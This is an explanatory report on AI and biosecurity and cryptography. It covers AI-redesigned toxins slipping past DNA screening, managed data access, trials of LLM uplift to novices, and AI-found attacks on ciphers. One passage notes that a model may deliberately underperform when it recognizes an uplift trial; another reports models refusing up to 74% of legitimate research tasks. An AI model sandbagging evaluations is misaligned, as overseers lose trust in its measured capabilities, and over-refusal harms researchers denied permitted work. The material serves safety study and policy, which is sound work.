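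The screening systems recognized nearly all of the original proteins, but their results varied widely on the redesigned ones. One tool caught only about 23%, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. After the software makers updated their products, the tools caught an average of 72%. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reported an average of 97% for the versions that seemed most likely to work.

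The 97% is the more useful figure if the team was right about which versions would work, since a toxin that has lost its effect is harmless. But that judgment also came from software, which predicted each protein's shape. Nobody made any of the redesigned toxins, so nobody knows how many harmful ones were missed before or after the fix.

Arturo Casadevall, the microbiologist who also assessed mirror life, said that laboratory work would be an important check on such findings but that the treaties against biological weapons might prohibit it. A replica bomblet caused a similar legal argument in the 1990s. Researchers in a separate laboratory study avoided the problem by redesigning harmless proteins and testing whether they still worked. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, take the results as evidence that current design tools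 may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and get past the updated software. Wittmann also co-wrote the laboratory study, so it is not an independent check. Its results are better evidence for the fix than for how dangerous the original gap was, because the comparison was with software that companies had already updated.

### Two weeks to fix, two years to publish

The DNA companies were the first to know, because Horvitz and Wittmann needed their help to run the test. The two men finished a report on the first toxin in late October 2023 and shared it with a few trusted people, some of them in government. A White House biosecurity adviser brought the report to the workshop and told Horvitz that he probably didn't want to distribute it. An official in the White House science office called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a term from computer security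 for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about and so have had no time to fix.

Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast in 2025 that the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. It took longer to find out whether the fix would work for other proteins. The team worked in confidence for ten months with software makers, DNA companies and biosecurity organizations. Around July 2024, it told the members of the industry consortium about the flaw and where to get the updated software.

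Only then did the team tell the public. It released the earlier version of the paper in December 2024 with many details left out, and the *Science* article restored a good number of them the following October. By then headlines about toxins escaping the screens were describing a gap that the main companies had closed more than a year before. (A company that doesn't screen its orders had nothing to update, of course.)

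The team spent most of the two years deciding what to publish. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity groups and policy experts, who gave contradictory advice. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could repeat the work and build on it. Others thought the possible consequences were so terrible that nobody should share such information.

In Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Beal suggested a rule for deciding whom to tell. The team thought that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment in a few hours might as well know about it. Beal compared keeping it secret from them to putting up a door behind someone who is already in the room. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly ask whether an attacker would have had the knowledge anyway. But Beal's rule doesn't account for people who could easily repeat the experiment and might never think of trying it.

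For each piece of data, the team also asked what someone could do with it and whether publishing it would change the risk. This let them release more than they had first planned. But *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. The reviewers wanted some of the details that the team had deliberately left out.

The reviewers' point about evidence was reasonable. Tessa Alexanian, one of the authors, said that people who had read earlier warnings about AI and biological weapons found this one much more convincing because it contained data. Many earlier papers had included little data, often for fear of information hazards.

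### Three tiers and a committee

Horvitz responded to the journal by proposing to publish the article and have a third party manage the sensitive material permanently. He took the idea to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva where Alexanian is technical lead. The redaction of the H5N1 papers had failed in 2012 partly because no organization could do this job.

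On the podcast, Alexanian explained the three tiers by how much work each would save someone who wanted to do harm. The first is the redesigned sequences, which would save that person from setting up the software to produce them. The second adds a record of whether the screening systems caught each sequence. The third is the team's code, which would provide the whole process ready-made.

The second tier clearly shows how testing a defense produces attack knowledge. A list of 76,000 designs of unknown value becomes more useful to an attacker once it shows which ones got past the defense. A software maker needs the same record to find out what to improve.

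Anyone who wants the restricted material applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. According to Alexanian, the process is meant to admit most applicants and look for reasons to exclude someone. Researchers without a recognizable institution can explain why they don't have one. Rejected applicants get a list of the reasons and can dispute them, and successful ones sign an agreement not to share the material.

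Much of this screening comes from the way DNA companies check their customers. Like those checks, a committee can catch a made-up laboratory but is unlikely to catch a real scientist with bad intentions. For example, an insider of the kind suspected in the 2001 anthrax mailings would have had excellent references.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that IBBIS can declassify restricted material when the risk has gone down. If IBBIS can't continue, another trusted organization is to take over. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the program in perpetuity, modeled on a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford. The announcement doesn't give the size of the endowment or the criteria for declassifying material.

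The rules will be much easier to loosen than to tighten. If IBBIS decides in five years that it has shared the data too freely, it can refuse new applicants, but it can't take back what earlier ones received. However, the material may not stay sensitive for long, and the endowment may well last longer than the hazard. As design tools improve, more people will be able to produce such sequences themselves, and as companies replace the 2023 software, the record of what got past it will matter less.

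### How it differs from a software patch

The team modeled its approach on computer security. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff, and the group organized itself like the emergency teams that respond to software flaws. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately tells a program's maker about a flaw, waits for a patch and then publishes. Researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that a slow company can't keep the flaw from customers indefinitely.

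The DNA team's fix was easier to distribute than a software patch can be, since a patch may have to reach millions of computers. A few dozen companies make up most of the organized DNA industry, and the team already had a group through which to reach them. The team also had less reason to hurry. Attackers hunt for software flaws all the time, so waiting two years to publish one would usually be reckless. If Diggans is right that hardly anyone is trying to order toxins, a long delay added little risk.

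But the fix was less complete than a good software patch. The updated screening systems still missed about 3% of the designs more likely to work, and Diggans pointed out that a new tool has no fixed set of things to detect. That is the main reason some of the data stayed restricted after the fix, at which point a software researcher would normally have published it.

The fix will probably also become less effective over time. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues published a harder test of the four screening tools. Two did well without changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. But Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to work less well as AI gets better at designing proteins. They want tools that predict what a protein does, and report that nobody has one ready for use. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre in 2025 also considered it a significant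 challenge to predict which new proteins could be dangerous.

The project is encouraging but limited evidence about the offense-defense balance. When researchers first looked for this attack, defenders could stop most of it with a few months' work. But that result pitted design tools from 2023 against defensive software from 2024. It is weak evidence about the balance once the technology matures, when people may be able to design a harmful protein that resembles nothing in nature.

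Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months, because the tools it tested were already two years old when the article came out. Each repetition would give defenders up-to-date results, but also produce another set of sensitive data to guard.

### Who can check it

Readers of the *Science* article can follow the argument and see the overall results, but they need IBBIS's permission to reproduce them in full. This is an improvement on the government's secret bioterrorism model, which no outsider could run, and on the case of the botulinum toxin whose discoverers withheld its sequence, because skeptics can at least apply for access. But it isn't clear how much a skeptic who signed a non-disclosure agreement and then found a mistake could show to other people.

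Eight of the article's twelve authors worked for organizations that make DNA or the software that screens it. Nobody else could have tested and repaired the systems, but this meant the companies helped to evaluate their own repairs. Alexanian's employer now decides who may see the data behind an article she helped write. An outside scientist who suspected that the 97% figure was too high would have to ask one of the article's contributors for the means to check it. The promise to give reasons for refusals helps, but an independent appeals process would help more.

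The main drawback of the vetting has been delay. Wittmann said that working out how to release the findings took between a year and a half and nearly two years, compared with about two months to write and expand the first paper. The largest DNA companies had the fix by the summer of 2024, so they didn't have to wait. The delay mostly affected other scientists, including any who might have used the data to build better screening tools. Some of the delay came from being the first to do this, and Wittmann hopes that the next team will be able to reuse the system. Even then, a committee will have to review each application while the applicant waits.

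If IBBIS ran out of money or closed, the endowment and the plan for a successor should keep the data available to those who need it. Neither would help if the data leaked, which could happen if an approved researcher were careless or someone broke into a university computer. A leak can't be undone, and each approval adds another place where one could happen. Dividing the material into tiers limits the damage, since an applicant who needs only the sequences doesn't have to receive the code.

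At least one other dataset, from the July 2026 test, is also available only through IBBIS, though the same group did most of that work. In 2025 Alexanian said that IBBIS was talking to other people with potentially hazardous data about restricting access in the same way. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published in January 2026, applies a related idea to the software itself, with checks on users that depend on the tool's risk. Microsoft has continued to promote the project as a model, most recently in *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026). There seems to be no public record of how many people have applied for the Paraphrase data, how many IBBIS has refused, or whether anyone outside the original team has used the data to check the results.

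## Trials of how much AI helps novices with dangerous biology

AI developers worry that a chatbot could help someone with little training begin work on a biological attack. DNA companies' order screening is meant to stop people at a later stage, when they already know what to order. If a chatbot's advice can replace years of study, many more people could attempt an attack. To test whether it can, researchers compare how well people do with and without one.

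They call the difference "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that uplift can be good or bad, depending on who benefits and for what purpose. An uplift figure means little unless the reader knows who the participants were, what they did, and whom they were compared with.

### Questions, red teams and trials

According to James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), developers test models for dangerous knowledge mainly through automated question sets, expert red-teaming and controlled uplift studies.

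Question sets are the easiest to repeat, because a computer can mark the answers and run the same test on every new model. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, about practical laboratory problems. But the questions show which problems experts think matter, so even someone who can't answer them can learn where the difficulties lie. With the answer key, that person would also learn how to overcome them.

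Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes how this happens. To write the company's private questions, experts first identified the laboratory work required for each phase of an attack with dangerous bacteria, viruses or toxins. They then rewrote that work around similar but less harmful organisms. The experts' original list is still hazardous, even though the finished questions are fairly harmless.

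In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model over a long conversation. They can notice things that fixed questions would miss, such as whether the model can distinguish good ideas from bad ones. The results depend heavily on which specialists take part. The specialists also have to grade the model's answers, and marking the mistakes in dangerous advice comes close to correcting it.

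A controlled uplift study comes closest to measuring what developers care about, which is how much AI helps novices with dangerous biology. It also records where people get stuck and what helps them continue, which anyone training a group of attackers would want to know.

### Harmless stand-ins

The most direct study would ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, but researchers don't do this. One reason, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is that studying how AI helps people develop weapons, or even publishing the results, could inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The results could also be information hazards. Governments classify much of the other relevant data, particularly on how states use AI.

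Researchers often give participants a harmless proxy task that needs similar skills, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. Others ask for a plan that nobody will carry out, or replace lab work with questions answered on a computer. A planning study can't infect anyone, but it can still produce a collection of attack plans.

### Plans on paper

The first well-known trials were of this kind. In one that the research organization RAND published in 2024, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. The model made no statistically significant difference to how viable the plans were, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). (The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the model made no difference, chance would still produce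 a gap at least that large 64% of the time.) OpenAI's trial the same year had 100 participants, half biology experts and half students, and found gains too small to be statistically significant. These results are now mainly of historical interest. RAND's teams used models from the summer of 2023, and a trial with 15 teams could have detected only a very large effect.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much bigger version. They recruited 527 people or teams with a little relevant education, but no degree in the field, to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Each received a target and the life story of a fictional attacker. Some used one of Amazon's unreleased models from the start, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and then improved it with the model. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved the model graded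 each plan at least four times.

Amazon decided in advance that uplift would count as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. The model met this threshold only for radiological plans, not for biological ones. Experts rated its instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biological plans, compared with 69% of the chemical ones, and estimated that the biological plans had an average 7% chance of successfully delivering a weapon. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filter, the model no longer exceeded the threshold when retested.

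Requiring both kinds of improvement makes a false alarm less likely, but it could also hide a real problem. In at least one of the four fields, Gupta and colleagues found that the effects on new and revised plans were both significant but in opposite directions. A model could therefore pass the test because it was bad at editing, even if it greatly helped people starting from nothing, who are the people the developers worry about.

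Unless Amazon has destroyed the plans, it now holds hundreds of them, with experts' scores for the accuracy and completeness of every step. The paper omits the plans but includes a chart of the stages at which the model helped most, so it still poses some information hazard.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site ran a practical test of how much AI helps novices with biology. It gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, five harmless tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots).

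Seventy-six participants were randomly assigned to use the internet alone, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. They were given safety rules, but nobody taught them any techniques or told them which materials to use.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant.

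The more detailed results slightly favor AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterward, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

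The range is so wide because hardly any participants completed the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would do so. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect in 2025, but its results are consistent with either a modest effect or none.

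The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project. It was harder in others, because they had to stop after eight weeks and weren't allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help.

### Large gains at a computer

Also in February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied computer-based tasks and seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific background and spent two months answering questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific training and could program. Each usually did one longer task, either with AI or without it.

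Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, which is still a large gain. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and expert virologists 22.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas the novices had ample time (up to 13 hours for the longest tasks).

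Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Yet the models often scored even higher on their own, so many of the novices seem to have lowered the scores. On a test of practical molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%.

### Why the two studies differ

The age of the models can't explain the difference, because both studies mainly used models from the first half of 2025. Chance may explain some of it, because the laboratory trial's estimate was imprecise. But that trial's results make it unlikely that AI improved success on a typical task by more than 2.6 times, and the computer-based study found a larger gain than that.

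Tacit knowledge is the most obvious explanation. A novice can get full marks on a computer-based test by copying the model's answer, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the advice by hand and notice when cells look unhealthy. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident in its models, while the group without AI increasingly thought that AI would have helped.

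Growing cells was much easier than experts had expected. They thought it would be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. Most participants failed later, when they had to assemble DNA, and a good part of that task happens on a screen.

The biosecurity organization SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to see what had gone wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported that the models had often given bad advice. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right pieces, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Since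 12 people finished the task, the success rate among those who had a chance could have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%. Hands-on skill may therefore have been less of an obstacle than the original analysis suggested.

SecureBio is not neutral, since some of its staff worked on the computer-based study and it has argued publicly that people overestimate the importance of tacit knowledge. The notebooks are still solid evidence, but they don't show that the other participants would have succeeded with better advice, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

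*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at SecureBio, separates basic techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks, from the judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. The scientists think critics overestimate the barrier because they lump the two together. About 131,500 people received biology degrees in the United States in 2022, and even high school students enter competitions to engineer organisms. That is a good argument about basic techniques, but it is less clear how often an attacker could do without the judgment. Most people who learn these techniques have also had a teacher, unlike the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial.

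Another difference is that a test of computer-based tasks normally gives the model a well-formed problem in technical language, often with a list of possible answers. In the laboratory, novices had to notice that they had a problem, describe it to the model, and recognize a wrong answer. Four in ten never uploaded a picture to the model. The heaviest users of the models did no better at growing cells than the lightest.

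In the computer-based study, AI gave no advantage on the long virology task, where people scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues had given participants the main scientific paper on the subject, which left them much less to look up. If much of AI's benefit comes from finding and explaining published research, it will matter less to people who have eight weeks to search the internet themselves.

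Both studies tested older models, which limits what they can show about current ones, though the models' age doesn't explain the gap between the studies. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, explains that developers also increasingly connect models to software that lets them plan and use other tools, which can make them more capable than the model alone. A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models could well find a larger effect. But the first trial took eight weeks to run and another six months to publish, so by the time a second one came out, people might again have stopped using the models it tested.

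### Publishing the result anyway

Zhang and colleagues call their paper a potential attention hazard. A lack of expertise used to keep untrained people away from hazardous experiments. The paper shows that a general-purpose chatbot can supply that expertise, so it could encourage someone to try. The label fits reasonably well, because AI companies had been warning the public about this possibility for years and the paper mostly added numbers.

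They argue that withholding the results would hide a rapidly changing risk from the people who have to respond to it and delay the development of rules, training and access controls. They reported only aggregate results and left out any detail that someone could misuse. The case for publication is stronger here than it was for the drug researchers who announced their 40,000 toxic molecules, because a handful of AI companies can change their models and governments can require them to. Private warnings to the companies would not have reached legislators or other scientists.

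Publishing one finding is harder to defend on these grounds. The paper reports that 89.6% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Developers can learn from this that their safeguards need work, but so can someone who is considering asking a model for help with a weapon. The figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the participants were answering test questions, and a safeguard that allows those might still stop someone who asks how to make a weapon.

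Active Site's advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publishing the laboratory trial and approved it. A finding that AI made no significant difference is unlikely to inspire an attacker. The trial paper and the later reanalysis each seem harmless alone, but together they reveal that an obstacle is shrinking. The paper shows which steps most people failed, and the reanalysis explains that newer models give better advice on one of them.

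Because the task was harmless and the techniques were routine, another team could study the participants' conversations and notebooks in detail and correct the original account. If the trial had used a real pathogen, hardly anyone could have seen its records.

### Public questions and private ones

Question sets differ a lot in how openly people can share them. The *Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy* benchmark (WMDP), released publicly in 2024, uses multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to what someone would need for a weapon. It leaves out the most sensitive facts, so a high score suggests that a model has dangerous knowledge without the questions revealing it. The 1,273 biology questions no longer separated models well by the time Meta tested Code World Model, a model for writing software. That model and three others all scored between 78% and 86%.

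Meta also used private tests of more sensitive knowledge. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers organisms that biosecurity experts consider especially important, the same four models scored between 31% and 48%, compared with 31% for human experts. The format is also harder, since a question can have several right answers. Meta published only the scores for this test and for its own tests, which included 400 questions that experts based on 60 laboratory procedures for 15 stand-in organisms.

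The more recent *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models refuse the right requests, using 107 tasks written by 14 experts. Sixty-one are legitimate research, and 46 are dangerous but look like ordinary work. Depending on the model and the software around it, the systems refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks but only 1% to 62% of the dangerous ones. Two example tasks are public, and access to the rest is restricted. As with the redesigned toxins, a record of which dangerous tasks were not refused would itself be useful to an attacker.

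Restricting access to questions can also make a test more accurate, even though secrecy usually makes research harder to trust. Scores mean little if test-takers have already seen the questions. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two public tests online, so the researchers stopped using one of those tests early. Models can likewise learn published questions during training.

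### What a harmless test can prove

Every change that makes a test safer adds an assumption needed to apply its result to a real attack. In the Nth Country Experiment, weapons specialists could judge an actual bomb design. In biology, researchers have to assume that results carry over from a harmless organism to a dangerous one, from separate steps to a whole project, and sometimes from on-screen questions to lab work.

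These trials can overestimate or underestimate how much AI would help a real attacker. Some developers remove information about pathogens from their models' training data, so a model might help a great deal with a harmless virus and very little with a dangerous one. But an attacker may be more skilled or more patient than a paid volunteer. Models can increasingly distinguish a test from ordinary use, according to Bengio and colleagues. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that a model may underperform if it recognizes an uplift trial, and that this could explain why one Anthropic model did worse than expected.

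Small gains at each step might also compound, which tests of single steps would miss. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of five independent steps, it would make success at all five more than five times as likely. Hong and colleagues' data show no sign of this, since they estimated that AI made people about 1.3 times as likely to complete the three core tasks together. But only nine people finished, so the data could hardly have shown such an effect.

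A test can also provide better evidence of danger than of safety. If novices with AI complete a difficult proxy task that nobody else can, that is reason to worry. If they fail, the task may have been too hard, the time too short or the volunteers too inexperienced with AI. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests cannot show that an AI system is safe, and that he didn't expect any amount of investment to change this soon.

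Outsiders also can't examine the private tests. Bengio and colleagues found that developers report their biological and chemical results in varying detail and sometimes withhold them entirely. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of developers' reports which found that none met a standard set of criteria for reporting such tests. James Zhang points out that this opacity may reduce information hazards, but it also prevents independent checks and makes it hard to compare companies' results. For example, Meta's report shows that Code World Model scored no higher than its rivals on questions about stand-in organisms, but readers can't judge whether those were the right questions.

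Developers reply that they have no acceptable alternative. Gupta and colleagues concede that experts' estimates of whether a plan would work are only projections, but say that "we cannot and must not permit execution of attack plans" outside a controlled setting. They want better proxies, and criteria fixed before the data come in so that nobody can reinterpret an awkward result. They are plainly right that the attacks must not be carried out, but that doesn't explain why outside experts shouldn't inspect a test. A proxy harmless enough to give to hundreds of volunteers is usually harmless enough to show to a few vetted reviewers, who, unlike the developers, would have no product to release.

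### From test scores to release decisions

These results matter because developers have promised to act on them. By April 2026, twelve companies had published policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and described the safeguards they would add if a model crossed one. For biology, the threshold is usually that a model could substantially help a relatively unskilled person make a weapon. The companies define that person differently. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while Google DeepMind refers to actors with low to medium resources. James Zhang found that some policies, including Nvidia's and Cohere's, describe no particular attacker. Companies could therefore disagree about whether the same trial result is alarming or reassuring.

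In 2025 several companies added safeguards without proof that their models had reached the threshold for dangerous capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. Its own trial, in which the model substantially helped people with proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, contributed to the decision. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent and a version of GPT-5, as did Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Adding safeguards as a precaution is a sensible way to use weak tests, since the company doesn't have to prove that success at a harmless task implies success at a dangerous one.

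Ruling out dangerous capabilities gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction, and said it might soon be difficult or impossible to show that a model was below its next threshold. Its Mythos model later outscored three quarters of human experts on one test, which the company treated as an early sign that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing that threshold. If test results can't show which side of a threshold a model is on, the decision to release it depends mostly on how far the company trusts its safeguards.

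Safeguards are least dependable in open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run without supervision. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that it did almost as well as the company's best closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, and that the release might add to what people could already do with open models.

Meta then compared its Code World Model with other models, including gpt-oss-120b. Meta's model scored at or below the level of the others, so the company concluded in May 2026 that releasing it openly was unlikely to add to the risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but each capable open model raises the level that the next one can reach without counting as an added danger. Gryphon's rule for virus research has the same weakness, because under it every publication made the next one easier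 to justify. Meta also did not test what would happen if someone retrained the model for harmful purposes, though it intends to.

Reflection AI has also released an open-weight model, its first, alongside the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). In the company's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, but someone who downloads the model can train that behavior away. If someone later finds that the model gives dangerous help, Reflection AI can't recall the downloaded copies.

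## Weaknesses in cryptography found by AI models in 2026

The biology trials measured how much AI models help novices do work that experts already know how to do. In cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret and proving who sent it, models have found attacks that were new to experts. Between July and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how much to reveal about several of these attacks, and their decisions ranged from publishing everything to naming nothing.

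Cryptography normally gives defenders a huge advantage. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every possible key, but adds almost no work for the defender. That advantage can disappear if someone finds a shortcut, and nobody has proved that the methods in everyday use have no shortcuts. Cryptographers trust a method mainly because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, so they can't learn how strong it is without looking for attacks.

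### Flaws in code and flaws in mathematics

Anthropic faced an easier version of the problem in April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. In a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. It kept those flaws secret but published digital fingerprints of some of its reports. Once it releases a report, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the report existed in April.

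Glasswing is large-scale coordinated disclosure, which can work because programmers can correct their mistakes. Some of the flaws were in cryptographic software that implemented sound mathematics incorrectly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) distinguishes these from flaws in the mathematics itself, which correcting the code cannot remove. Everyone who relies on a flawed algorithm has to switch to another, and two computers can use the new one together only when both support it.

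Switching to a new algorithm also doesn't protect messages that someone has already intercepted. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own, warned in a press release quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. A patch protects a computer from a software flaw afterward, but nobody can strengthen the encryption on a rival's copy of a diplomatic cable recorded in 2024.

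Defenders have replacements for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families of public-key cryptography in use. Governments and companies have spent years preparing for quantum computers large enough to break both, though nobody has built one yet. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, has approved "post-quantum" algorithms that rely on other mathematical problems.

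### July: a candidate standard and a weakened cipher

On July 28 Anthropic published two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for an additional post-quantum standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Working with a researcher who did not specialize in that kind of mathematics, the model halved HAWK's effective key size in about 60 hours, with usage costs of about $100,000. For one small version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

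The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher. The version of AES that Anthropic studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers regularly attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the safety margin. Mythos Preview sped up the best known attack of its kind on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. Nobody could ever carry out the attack, because it still requires getting the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choosing, about 40 million trillion trillion.

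Anthropic released full papers on both attacks, demonstration code for the one on HAWK, and a record of the model's reasoning about AES. It had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and shown advance copies to the US government and companies. Publication put nobody's data at risk, since no product used HAWK and the full AES was unaffected. NIST also runs its competitions in public so that people find such weaknesses before anyone depends on the algorithms. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would have restored its strength but removed much of its appeal, and its designers withdrew it the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com.

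The papers did create an idea hazard for other ciphers, because they made it widely known that a general-purpose model could do work like this for the price of a modest research grant. Anthropic itself warned that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve and might contain weaknesses that models would soon find. It also asked how researchers should react if a model broke something people relied on. It thought that academia, government and industry, which had only a few months to find an answer, would have to work on it together.

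### November: a theoretical attack on the replacements

On November 16, Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers a collection of results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. A practical attack on these standards would have been alarming, since everyone is supposed to be moving to them.

The attack turned out to be very far from practical. Some of the cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess such discoveries, and its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on November 30, the day Anthropic published. It found that, against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are themselves infeasible. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> operations on a quantum computer would be far too few. The result matters because if someone scaled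 the standards up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also explained that the work does not break lattice-based cryptography.

The review group advised organizations to keep adopting the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer could break their current systems. However, it expected someone to improve the attack soon and could not say whether improvements would ever threaten real systems. It therefore wanted NIST to approve more algorithms based on different mathematics, and engineers to build systems in which one algorithm can quickly replace another.

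The two weeks of private review let outside experts publish a verdict on the same day as the result. But the secrecy was imperfect, and rumors spread. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, recounts that *Nature* ran a story on November 26 speculating about a devastating breakthrough. A cryptic social media post then sent people to the review group's new website, which listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported on November 29 that no public evidence confirmed a practical break. Knodel writes that by then people were treating the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe, though it was meant to give calm advice.

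The review group also asked AI companies to report their failures, including what they had tried, which systems they could not break, and how much effort they had spent on each. Anthropic had partly done this. It reported finding no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on those built from less structured lattices. The group counted this as meaningful evidence that the systems built from less structured lattices are secure. Reporting failures may be the safest way to learn how strong a defense is, because a failed attack gives an adversary little to use. It becomes less safe when some attacks succeed, because an adversary could work out which systems were broken from a complete list of those that held up.

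### December 2 to 5

In June, an executive order required American federal agencies to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) gave agencies instructions for carrying out the order. On December 2, the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the move. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that these discoveries combined with quantum computing were a significant threat.

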